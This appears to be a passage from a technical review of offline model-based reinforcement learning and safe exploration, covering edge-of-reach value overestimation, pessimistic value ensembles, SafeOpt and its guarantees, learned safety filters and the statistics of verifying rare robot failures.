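The simulated data then contain a step from 14 to 15 but none from 15, so the update for 14 uses the value of 15, which no update corrects directly. Some rollouts also end at position 12, but others pass through it or start close enough to continue past it, and those provide the updates that correct its value.

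Suppose there is no reward near position 15, but the untrained network happens to give it a value of 50. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the error spreads back, giving position 14 a value of 49.5, position 13 a value of 49.0, and eventually position 10 a value of 47.5. The policy now goes right. As in model exploitation, choosing the highest estimate favours values that are too high.

The values can then keep growing, because one network stores all of them and raising one also raises its neighbours. If the network extrapolates so that position 15 is always worth 5% more than position 14, every update multiplies the value of 14 by $0.99 \times 1.05 \approx 1.04$, making it about 48 times as large after 100 updates. A single attempt to earn a reward from position 15 would start to correct this, but the robot always arrives too late to try.

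Sims and colleagues call such states *edge-of-reach*. Some policy can reach them at the last step of a rollout, but no policy can reach them earlier. For noisy dynamics, the definition also includes states that any policy would almost never reach earlier.

### Evidence for this explanation

As expected, training on D4RL with a learned model and no penalty inflated the value estimates, which rose above $10^{10}$ on a walker dataset. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a constant reward gives a value 100 times its size, so accurate values that large would require rewards of about $10^8$ per step. The rewards that the agent sampled in the model stayed below 10 and were no higher than the true ones (both averaged 3.96 on the walker). The agent had therefore not found places where the model wrongly predicted enormous rewards.

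Sims and colleagues then built a task in which they could correct only the suspected states. Each action is added to a point's current position on a plane to give its next position, and rollouts start in a central square. A full episode has 30 steps, but the agent trains on rollouts of 10. Even with the true dynamics, its values grew without limit. Performance improved for about 25 rounds of training, after which the policy began to drift towards states with no data. By round 160 it was reaching the edge-of-reach states, and the final policy moved towards one of them regardless of the reward.

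Replacing the value estimates at edge-of-reach states with the correct ones allowed the agent to learn the task. The correction affected only 0.4% of the states sampled during training. This result is the most direct evidence for the mechanism, because the dynamics, rewards and rollout length all stayed the same. The correction isn't a practical remedy, because it requires knowing the right values in advance.

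### Pessimism about values

Their practical remedy, Reach-Aware Value Learning or RAVL, trains an ensemble of value networks and uses the lowest estimate in each update:

$$Q_n(s,a) \leftarrow r + \gamma \min_{i} Q_i\big(s', \pi(s')\big).$$

The networks learn similar values for states with many updates, but nothing makes their estimates agree at edge-of-reach states. With ten networks and normally distributed estimates, the minimum is about 1.5 standard deviations below the mean. If the estimates average 50, a standard deviation of 1 gives a minimum of about 48, while a standard deviation of 20 gives about 19. In the task on the plane, the estimates did differ much more at edge-of-reach states. RAVL also includes a term that keeps the networks from becoming too alike, since taking the minimum doesn't help if they all make the same mistake.

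RAVL still uses epistemic uncertainty, but about the value of a state rather than what happens next. Even when an agent knows exactly which state an action leads to, it may not know that state's value.

With a learned model, RAVL averages 77.3 across the twelve locomotion datasets and MOBILE averages 80.0. RAVL's advantage is that it keeps working as the model improves, but these scores don't show that it beats a well-tuned dynamics penalty on today's models.

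### Why the old penalties worked

Sims and colleagues conclude that dynamics penalties had been dealing with edge-of-reach states by accident. The dynamics model's uncertainty and the share of edge-of-reach states both tend to rise with distance from the recorded data, so a penalty on uncertainty also makes edge-of-reach states less attractive. On three datasets, MOPO's penalty correlated with the disagreement among RAVL's value networks at 0.49, 0.43 and 0.27.

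These modest correlations show only that the accident is possible. A stronger test would compare applying the dynamics penalty only at edge-of-reach states with applying it only everywhere else. Still, the true-dynamics experiment shows that the original explanation is incomplete. A higher score after adding an uncertainty penalty is therefore weak evidence that the penalty measures model error, because the penalty may instead be correcting a fault in how the agent learns values.

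The experiment doesn't contradict MOPO's theorem. Yu and colleagues write that the agent recovers the optimal policy when the model is perfect and $u$ is zero. This is true of the algorithm in their proof, which solves the whole task in the model, but the proof doesn't cover the implementation, which learns values from short rollouts.

The result also applies to a limited range of tasks and methods. The test tasks were deterministic, and Sims and colleagues acknowledge that learned models are already very accurate on these benchmarks, which makes edge-of-reach the main problem. In a noisy task, a perfect model would predict the real noise, so MOPO's penalty wouldn't vanish. The claim that *all* penalised methods fail also fits MOReL poorly, because Kidambi and colleagues trained its policy with a policy-gradient method rather than with value updates on short rollouts.

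The MOReL results are one of the better arguments for keeping a dynamics penalty. When Kidambi and colleagues removed the pessimism, performance on three of their four robots quickly got worse after a few hundred policy updates, and they suggest that the policy was exploiting the model. Short rollouts can't easily explain this decline. Sims and colleagues themselves kept a dynamics penalty when they tested RAVL on tasks with camera images, because it improved the results. They treat model error as a separate problem from the one RAVL addresses, and recommend combining RAVL with a dynamics penalty where both problems matter.

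### Long rollouts in place of a penalty

If the harm comes from values at the ends of short rollouts, another solution is to make the rollouts longer. After $H$ simulated steps, the value of the last state has a weight of $\gamma^H$. For $\gamma = 0.99$, this weight is 0.95 after 5 steps, 0.53 after 64 and less than 0.01 after 512. The rest of the estimated return comes from simulated rewards, so longer rollouts make the agent depend more on its dynamics model and less on untrained values.

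*Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman and colleagues, 2025) introduces NEUBAY, an agent built on this idea. NEUBAY trains 100 dynamics models and uses a single one throughout each rollout, as in posterior sampling. It does not penalize uncertain rewards, and uses disagreement between the models' mean predictions only to decide when to stop a rollout, much as Infoprop uses entropy. The policy has a memory, so after training it can work out from experience which model resembles the real system.

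A choice between two slot machines shows what this approach can gain. The recorded data cover only the first machine, which pays 0.5 per play on average. Suppose the second machine either pays 1 on every play or never pays, and the two cases are equally likely. Over 100 plays, an agent with a large uncertainty penalty uses only the first machine and expects to earn 50. An agent without the penalty tries the second machine once, stays with it if it pays, and otherwise switches to the first. It earns 100 in the first case and expects 49.5 in the second, for an average of about 75. This gain depends on the agent being allowed to try an action that isn't in the data. In a similar experiment, Ni and colleagues found that the agent without a penalty did slightly worse when the unseen machine was bad and much better when it was good.

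On the robot tasks, Ni and colleagues varied the level of disagreement that ends a rollout. The most permissive setting ends a rollout only when disagreement exceeds the highest value on any recorded step. Its longer rollouts typically ran for 64 to 512 steps. The table gives the average score on D4RL's twelve locomotion datasets.

| Rollout stops when disagreement exceeds | Average score |
|---|---|
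| The highest value in the data | 80.1 |
| The 99.9th percentile | 69.6 |
| The 99th percentile | 45.1 |
| The 90th percentile | 22.5 |

When training failed under the strict settings, the value estimates were far too high. This supports the account by Sims and colleagues, even though they used perfect models and short rollouts and these experiments used learned models and longer ones.

Judging by NEUBAY's overall results, penalties are still useful. NEUBAY had the best average score on 7 of 33 datasets, and only three of those gains were statistically significant. On D4RL locomotion, the best conservative method averaged 83.6. On tasks where a simulated ant must cross a maze, NEUBAY averaged 28.8, compared with 64.9 for the best model-based method. Ni and colleagues also chose two settings for each dataset by testing policies in the true environment, which is common in this field but which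 a real offline user couldn't do.

Adding small penalties on dynamics uncertainty to the same agent left the locomotion average almost unchanged, while the largest penalty lowered it to 57.4. But on the hopper, a penalty raised the score from 54.2 to 105.8 with medium data and from 24.5 to 48.2 with random data. Such penalties can therefore help even when rollouts are long.

Other recent work keeps the halting rule in a milder form. *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) ends a rollout when it enters an unreliable region and counts all later rewards as zero. The update at that point therefore doesn't use an untrained value estimate, as it could if the rollout were merely cut short.

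### Sets of plausible values

Taking the minimum over value networks, as RAVL does, is a crude form of pessimism. *Epistemic Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Chenreddy and Delage, 2026) replaces the minimum with a set of plausible values for all the actions in a state, and trains the policy against the worst member of that set. The set resembles the credal sets discussed earlier, with action values in place of probabilities.

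Suppose one network estimates the values of two actions as 10 and 0, and another estimates them as 0 and 10. Taking the minimum separately for each action gives 0 and 0, so a policy that picks either action with equal probability appears to be worth 0, even though its value is 5 under both networks' estimates. A set that contains only the two networks' estimates and the mixtures between them gives the correct worst case of 5. Chenreddy and Delage prove that taking the minimum separately is the special case of their method in which the set is a box.

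The paper also examines data from people with different attitudes to risk. If a cautious operator always replaces a machine early, the records contain almost nothing about running a worn one, however many there are. In the paper's tests, the new sets were more robust than ensembles on such data.

The method doesn't guarantee that the set has the right size. Chenreddy and Delage note that, without an added constraint, training can shrink the distribution of values to a single estimate, which would remove the pessimism. Their method also learns without a dynamics model, so these tests don't show whether better-shaped sets would prevent the collapse that Sims and colleagues found on short rollouts.

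## Safe exploration: proofs, simulated failures and robot trials

Exploration can cause harm, unlike learning from recorded data. *Safe exploration* means gathering new experience while keeping to constraints throughout learning, which is stricter than requiring a safe policy at the end. Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026) point out in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* that many algorithms for constrained problems are safe only once they have converged.

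### Average limits and limits at every step

A constraint can limit the average cost of an episode or apply at every step. The corridor robot without a moisture sensor slips 10 times in 100 crossings on average, so it meets an average limit of 15 slips but breaks a rule against ever slipping. Even under the average limit, it will occasionally slip more than 15 times. Average limits suit costs that add up, such as wear, better than they suit accidents. If a crash has a cost of 1,000 and the average cost per episode may not exceed 15, a policy that crashes once every hundred episodes is acceptable, because its average is 10. Eisele and colleagues object to average limits because a single collision can be catastrophic.

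Limits that must hold at every step are harder to meet. If random disturbances can be arbitrarily large, no policy can rule out failure forever, so Eisele and colleagues ask only for a high probability of avoiding failure over a finite number of steps. Even then, small risks add up, and a 0.1% chance of failure per step becomes a 39% chance over 500 steps. The agent also has to act before anything has gone wrong. For example, a walking robot that jumps too hard can do nothing in mid-air to stay under a height limit. Eisele and colleagues therefore call a state *safe* if no failure has happened yet, and *viable* if some policy can still avoid one.

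Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty both raise the chance of failure, but only epistemic uncertainty shrinks with more data. Suppose a robot has to stop in front of a wall. Its stopping point differs from the target by a fixed but unknown error plus fresh noise on every attempt. The noise has a standard deviation of 1 cm, and the robot's prior for the fixed error has a standard deviation of 3 cm. The table gives the gap the robot must leave between its expected stopping point and the wall to keep the chance of a collision at 1 in 1,000.

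| Earlier stops | Epistemic variance (cm²) | Aleatoric variance (cm²) | Gap needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.00 | 1 | 9.8 cm |
| 1 | 0.90 | 1 | 4.3 cm |
| 9 | 0.11 | 1 | 3.3 cm |
| 99 | 0.01 | 1 | 3.1 cm |

Experience lets the robot use space it previously had to avoid. The last 3.1 cm are due to noise, and only better brakes would reduce them.

### SafeOpt

In 2015, Sui, Gotovos, Burdick and Krause turned this idea into SafeOpt, an algorithm with a proof. SafeOpt searches for the best setting of a system without trying settings that might be unsafe. *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes* (2015) builds on it to tune the controller of a small four-rotor aircraft.

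SafeOpt models the unknown function $f$ with a Gaussian process, which gives a mean $\mu(x)$ and a standard deviation $\sigma(x)$ for every setting $x$. The standard deviation is epistemic, since it expresses doubt about $f$ itself. In the version that *A Multi-Fidelity Bayesian Approach to Safe Controller Design* (2023) describes, safe settings are those where $f$ is at most $h$, and the confidence interval is

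$$\mu(x) \pm \sqrt{\beta}\,\sigma(x).$$

The algorithm also needs a *Lipschitz constant* $L$, a limit on how fast $f$ can change: two settings a distance $d$ apart can differ in $f$ by at most $Ld$. Let $u(x)$ be the upper end of the interval at a setting already known to be safe. Another setting $x'$ is then safe as well if

$$u(x) + L\,d(x,x') \leq h .$$

Suppose a two-wheeled robot must not lean by more than 10 degrees. Its lean depends on its speed and changes by at most 20 degrees for each metre per second, and its engineers know that 0.5 m/s is safe. After some tests at that speed, the predicted lean has a mean of 5 degrees and a standard deviation of 1 degree. With $\sqrt\beta = 2$, the upper end of the interval is 7 degrees, which is 3 degrees below the limit. Every speed within $3/20 = 0.15$ m/s of 0.5 m/s is therefore safe, and the safe set grows from a single speed to the range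 from 0.35 to 0.65 m/s.

The robot can extend this range in two ways. More tests at 0.5 m/s might halve the standard deviation, which would lower the upper end of the interval to 6 degrees and widen the range to 0.30–0.70 m/s. The robot can also test at the edge of the range, 0.65 m/s. If the upper end there turns out to be 8 degrees, speeds up to 0.75 m/s become safe. SafeOpt considers the safe settings that might be the best or might expand the safe set, and tests the one with the widest interval. Like the exploring agents in the earlier experiments, it seeks out epistemic uncertainty, but only where it can already rule out failure.

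Because the safe set grows outwards from its starting point, SafeOpt can miss the best setting. If the robot is stable below 0.8 m/s and above 1.2 m/s but falls over in between, SafeOpt will never find the faster range when it starts from the slower one. Another weakness is that the limit $h$ applies to $f$, the average lean at a given speed, and not to the lean in each test. If wind gusts add noise with a standard deviation of 2 degrees, a speed with an average lean of 9 degrees counts as safe, yet the robot exceeds 10 degrees in about 31% of tests. Its engineers would have to lower $h$ to prevent this.

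### How common practice breaks the guarantee

SafeOpt's guarantee needs a safe starting point, a correct Lipschitz constant and valid intervals, meaning that with high probability they contain the true function at every setting throughout the search. Whether the intervals are valid depends on the number that multiplies the standard deviation. In a formula that Vignola and colleagues use for the same purpose, this multiplier is

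$$B + \sqrt{2\left(\gamma + 1 + \ln\frac{m}{\eta}\right)},$$

where $m$ is the number of outputs and $\eta$ is the accepted chance that the intervals fail. $\gamma$ is the most information that the data so far could have provided. $B$ is an upper bound on a norm that measures how large and irregular the unknown function is.

With $B = 1$, $\gamma = 5$, one output and a 1% chance of failure, the multiplier is 5.6. Users might prefer a smaller multiplier because, for the two-wheeled robot, this one would raise the upper end of the first interval from 7 to 10.6 degrees, and the safe set could not expand until further tests had reduced the standard deviation.

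Users often replace the theoretical multiplier with a rule of thumb, which voids all the theoretical guarantees. In *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, Fiedler and colleagues (2024) tested whether this matters in practice by running SafeOpt 10,000 times on a test function, each time from a random safe starting point. They found that invalid intervals could lead to real safety violations. They propose computing the multiplier from up-to-date theory instead, but this still requires a value for $B$. That value can't be determined from any finite set of measurements, because a function can always be more irregular between the measured points.

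*Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025) describes a variant called LoSBO that avoids the problem by judging safety using only the Lipschitz constant and a limit on the measurement noise. If the robot measures a lean of 5 degrees at 0.5 m/s and its measurements are off by at most 1 degree, the true lean is at most 6 degrees, so speeds up to 0.70 m/s are safe whatever the Gaussian process predicts. A bad multiplier can then only slow the search. Engineers can sometimes derive the Lipschitz constant from physics or a detailed simulation, but the guarantee depends on getting it right. If the true constant were 50 instead of 20, the lean at 0.70 m/s could be as high as 16 degrees.

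### From single settings to dynamics

SafeOpt treats every test as a fresh start, but a moving robot carries its state from one step to the next, so a harmless action can lead to a state from which it can't recover. *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees* (Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues, 2017) handles this with a *Lyapunov function*, which gives each state a number that behaves like energy. If the number falls at every step throughout a suitable region, the system can't leave that region. When the dynamics model is learned, the number has to fall for every next state within the model's confidence interval.

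For example, suppose that a robot leans by $s$ degrees and its model predicts that the controller will halve the lean at each step. Most of the data come from near the upright position, so the interval widens away from it and extends $0.1s^2$ degrees either side of the prediction. With the size of the lean as the Lyapunov function, the condition is

$$0.5|s| + 0.1s^2 < |s|,$$

which holds for leans of less than 5 degrees. If more data halve the width of the interval, the safe region doubles to 10 degrees. Berkenkamp and colleagues prove that, under assumptions about smoothness expressed by a Gaussian process, an agent can collect such data without leaving the safe region and expand it.

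In *Learning-based Model Predictive Control for Safe Exploration and Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Koller, Berkenkamp and colleagues instead check each plan before the robot follows it. They compute intervals that contain the whole predicted trajectory with high probability and require these to satisfy the constraints. Each plan must also end in a region where the robot can remain safe, which ensures that a safe action exists at every later step. They tested the method on a pendulum and on a pole balanced on a cart. The method must solve an optimisation problem at every step, and its Gaussian process slows down as data accumulate, since ten times as many data points take about a thousand times as much computation.

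### Constraints on many sampled models

A guarantee against every dynamics function inside the confidence intervals requires finding the worst one, which is generally intractable. Vignola and colleagues check a finite sample instead. Their algorithm, SBSRL, works as follows:

1. Draw $M$ possible dynamics functions from a Gaussian process centred on a starting model.
2. Clip each function so that it lies within the current confidence intervals.
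3. Choose the policy with the highest predicted reward whose expected cost stays below a tightened limit in *every* sampled function.
4. Also require the policy to pass through enough epistemic uncertainty, so that the agent keeps learning.
5. Run the policy for one episode, update the Gaussian process and return to step 2. Stop when no safe policy meets the requirement in step 4.

If at least one of the sampled functions is close enough to the truth, a policy that is safe in all of them is safe in that one, and the tightened limit covers the remaining difference. The agent therefore doesn't need to identify which sampled function is closest. The requirement in step 4 makes the agent choose a more exploratory policy only when the policy with the highest reward wouldn't gather enough information.

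By the theorem, with probability at least $1 - 2\delta$, the expected cost is within the original limit in every episode. For $\delta = 0.05$, there is at least a 90% chance that every policy used in a training run meets the limit. The limit applies to the average cost of a policy, not to each trajectory. Vignola and colleagues also prove that the agent stops after a finite number of episodes with a policy close to the best one it could reach through safe changes.

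The conditions resemble SafeOpt's. The noise has to be normally distributed, the true dynamics may differ from the starting model only by a function with a norm of at most $B$, and at least one policy must be safe, with some margin, under all the dynamics that this allows. In addition, $M$ has to be large enough. For a state with $m$ dimensions, the requirement is

$$M \geq \frac{\ln \delta}{\ln\!\big(1 - e^{-m(B^2/2 + \phi)}\big)},$$

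where $\phi$ increases as the closest sample has to be closer to the truth. If $B = 2$, $\phi = 3$ and $\delta = 0.05$, one dimension requires 444 samples and four dimensions require about 1.5 billion.

The tightened limit also has to be achievable. If the closest sample is within $\zeta$ of the truth in each of the $m$ dimensions, the limit falls by $\zeta\sqrt{m}\,T^2C/\sigma$ for episodes of $T$ steps, a maximum cost of $C$ per step and noise with a standard deviation of $\sigma$. With one dimension, 100 steps, a maximum cost of 1 and $\sigma = 0.1$, a $\zeta$ of 0.001 lowers the limit by 100, the highest cost any episode could have. Aleatoric uncertainty makes the guarantee easier to obtain in this proof, because the reduction is divided by $\sigma$. Noise makes two slightly different models harder to tell apart, so their expected costs differ less.

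Vignola and colleagues acknowledge that the required number of samples can be large, but report that far fewer are enough in practice. Their experiments with Gaussian processes used 30. The main experiments also drew new values at every step instead of following one function throughout. Their theory doesn't cover this shortcut, so the results are evidence about the approach, but the theorem doesn't explain them.

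The evidence is still useful because the main comparison changes only how the agent handles epistemic uncertainty. On two simulated tasks, swinging up a pendulum and swinging up a pole on a cart, SBSRL stayed within the limit in every episode across five seeds. An otherwise similar agent that checked only the mean prediction violated the limit on both tasks.

### Replacing the Gaussian process with networks

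For larger problems, Vignola and colleagues replace the sampled functions with an ensemble of five neural networks, each with its own estimate of the policy's cost. They describe this version as a heuristic that the theorems do not cover, because the proof requires one sample close to the truth and nothing ensures that any of the five networks is close. If all five underestimate a robot's stopping distance, the robot can still hit a wall under a policy that all five predict will stop it in time. In simulations by Jiménez and colleagues, ensembles understated their variance and their members shared errors, which suggests that this is a practical concern.

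Vignola and colleagues report that the network version nevertheless stayed within its limits in every episode when they tested it in simulation on five tasks, including a race car and a humanoid, with 25 runs per task. In the same tests, MBPO, which does not account for safety, exceeded the limits on some tasks. On the cart and pole, five networks were enough, and larger ensembles kept a wider margin but earned slightly less reward.

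These runs began with a model trained on recorded data, and the policy that collected the data could itself be unsafe. The results exclude any harm done during data collection. Vignola and colleagues regard some prior knowledge as unavoidable, since an agent that knows nothing about the dynamics can't certify any policy as safe.

### Learned safety filters

A *safety filter* sits between the policy and the robot and replaces unsafe actions with safe ones, so the policy can be trained to maximize reward without restriction. Eisele and colleagues' algorithm, Dyna-SAuR, trains such a filter using Infoprop rollouts inside the trusted region. In each round, it trains a probabilistic ensemble on all the data so far, then trains the filter entirely on rollouts simulated by the ensemble. Finally, it trains a policy with the filter on and adds the new real experience to the data.

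For a cart that accepts any force between −1 and 1, the filter outputs a direction and a cut-off. If it allows only forces of at least 0.5 and the policy proposes 0.2, the cart receives 0.5. For robots with several motors, the filter applies the same rule in more dimensions, where a flat boundary separates the permitted actions from the rest. A small penalty on strict cut-offs discourages the filter from restricting the policy more than necessary.

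The filter learns from a reward of 1 for every simulated step that is both safe and inside the trusted region. A step that is unsafe or outside the trusted region ends the rollout with a reward of −100 (for a discount factor of 0.99), so Dyna-SAuR treats entering an uncertain region as a failure. As the data grow, the trusted region expands and the filter permits more. The filter's value estimates give a lower bound on the expected number of steps before failure in the model. A value of 0 corresponds to at least 69 expected steps, and a value of 90 to at least 298.

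Eisele and colleagues compared Dyna-SAuR with three methods, using ten seeds each:

- PPO-Lagrangian, a standard constrained method, limits failures only on average.
- DH-RL learns a safety filter through direct interaction, without a learned dynamics model.
- Infoprop-Dyna uses a similar dynamics model but has no safety mechanism.

In the first task, a cart had to carry a balanced pole to a goal near the end of its track. Dyna-SAuR failed at most once on each of the ten seeds. In the second, a simulated two-legged walker had to keep its height and torso angle within limits. Eisele and colleagues report that Dyna-SAuR had at least a hundred times fewer failures than any of the other methods on both tasks. It earned more reward than the other two safe methods on the cart and about as much as PPO-Lagrangian on the walker. Infoprop-Dyna earned the most reward on both tasks.

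These counts leave out the starting data, which Eisele and colleagues collected without safety constraints. The cart needed 30,000 steps of such data and the walker 4 million, a hundred times as many as each later round adds. PPO-Lagrangian and DH-RL had the same number of steps before the count began, so the comparison is fair in that respect. But anyone trying this on a real walking robot would first need the 4 million steps, and the robot might fall many times while producing them.

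The experiments also don't show how much of the improvement comes from avoiding regions of high epistemic uncertainty, because Eisele and colleagues did not test a filter that avoids failures but ignores this uncertainty. They did remove the compact description of the cut-off, the penalty on strictness and the choice of informative starting states in turn, and each removal hurt either reward or safety.

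They did check whether the models were accurate inside the trusted region. For five successive models of the cart, they compared predictions with the true next state on two grids of 81 × 81 states, using 32 actions in each state. Every prediction inside the trusted region had an error below 0.01, and the accurate region was considerably larger than the trusted one. This is better evidence than a percentile of the ensemble's uncertainty, because it would have revealed an error shared by all the networks. But the check covers only single-step predictions for a simple system, and each grid holds two of the four state variables at zero.

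Frauenknecht and colleagues state that Dyna-SAuR gives no rigorous guarantee because its filter is an approximation learned from samples. They contrast it with UPSi, the method of *Uncertainty-Aware Predictive Safety Filters for Probabilistic Neural Network Dynamics* (2026). Instead of using a trained filter, UPSi searches before each action for a plan that would keep the system within its constraints after that action, and changes the action if it finds none.

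To check a plan, UPSi computes a *reachable set* for each future step. This set should contain every state the system could be in at that step. Suppose a robot is 20 cm from a wall and moves between 2 and 4 cm towards it at each step. After four steps, it has moved between 8 and 16 cm, so the plan is safe up to that point. After five steps, it may have moved 20 cm and touched the wall, so the plan must make it turn or brake earlier. UPSi builds these sets from a probabilistic ensemble and also requires the model to be certain along the plan.

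Frauenknecht and colleagues report that UPSi substantially reduced failures during training. However, they tested a simplified version, so the rigorous construction does not guarantee this result. The UPSi paper lists these simplifications and the slow convergence of the search as its main limitations, and leaves hardware to future work.

### Filters for camera images

Dyna-SAuR and UPSi work with physical states, such as positions and speeds. UNISafe, from *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025), is designed for robots that rely on cameras. It learns from a fixed dataset how a compressed latent state changes, and adds the model's epistemic uncertainty to that state as an extra quantity. It counts states as failures if their uncertainty exceeds a calibrated threshold. UNISafe then identifies the states from which the robot can still avoid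 both these and the known failures, and overrides the policy with a backup action when necessary.

UNISafe measures uncertainty with the Jensen–Rényi divergence. According to Nabail and colleagues, this worked better in the UNISafe experiments than measures of total uncertainty or data density. A filter based on total uncertainty would tend to block any action with a random outcome, even a harmless one whose distribution of outcomes the model predicts perfectly.

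The UNISafe paper says that the filter does not formally guarantee a zero failure rate, and it lists the quality of the learned model as a limitation. The filter's uncertainty measure also assumes that the next latent state is normally distributed. Suppose a block is equally likely to fall left or right. A normal distribution peaks in the middle, where the block never lands. If every network makes this mistake, their predictions agree and the epistemic estimate is low. The drift towards familiar states that Berger and colleagues found in latent models could also keep the estimate low, and the filter would then permit actions it should block.

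### Robot trials and rare failures

Vignola and colleagues also tested their network version on a real remote-controlled race car, which had to reach a goal behind an obstacle made of tyres. The car received commands 60 times a second, with delays in its motors and position measurements. The agent needed prior knowledge, so they first trained the model on 25,000 recorded steps, about seven minutes of driving, from a policy that was safe but not very good.

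They then ran 75 episodes of learning with each of three random seeds. The baseline had the same starting data but applied the limit only to the average of the five cost estimates. SBSRL improved on the starting policy and stayed within the limit throughout, while the baseline had higher costs during training.

The cost in this trial was the kinetic energy lost in collisions, and the limit of 15 allowed light contact with the tyres. Vignola and colleagues report the mean cost over the three seeds and its standard error, but not the number of collisions. The mean can be within the limit even if one run had a serious crash. For example, if two runs had a cost of 0 in some episode and the third had a cost of 40, the mean would be 13.3.

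Even a perfect record would give little information about rare failures. If a robot fails in a fraction $p$ of independent runs, the chance of seeing no failure in $n$ runs is $(1-p)^n$, or about $e^{-pn}$ for small $p$. This chance drops below 5% when $pn$ exceeds $\ln 20 \approx 3$. So, at 95% confidence, $n$ runs without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of up to about $3/n$, a result known as the *rule of three*.

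| Runs without failure | Rule of three | Exact upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100% | 63% |
| 10 | 30% | 26% |
| 75 | 4.0% | 3.9% |
| 225 | 1.3% | 1.3% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.1% |

Suppose that none of the 225 race-car episodes exceeded the limit. If the episodes were independent, the true violation rate could still be as high as 1.3%, or one episode in 75. But episodes with the same seed share a model and its errors, so there are fewer independent trials. There are only three trials for estimating how often a whole training run includes a violation, and seeing no violations in three runs is compatible with a rate of 63%.

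A small trial can reveal a large difference between two methods. If a baseline fails in half of its runs, a new method that is no better has only a 3% chance of succeeding five times in a row. But it takes about 3,000 runs without a failure to show that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000, and about 3 million to show that it is below 1 in a million. These figures also apply only if conditions stay the same, so runs without a failure on a dry track don't show that failures are rare on a wet one.

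Researchers can learn more from the same trials by checking the model's prediction intervals as well as counting accidents. A robot that makes 60 predictions a second lets them check thousands of times whether the true next state falls outside a 99% interval. If the standard deviation were 5.2 times too small, as in one of the ensembles described earlier, about 62% of outcomes would fall outside, and researchers would notice the fault within seconds of driving.
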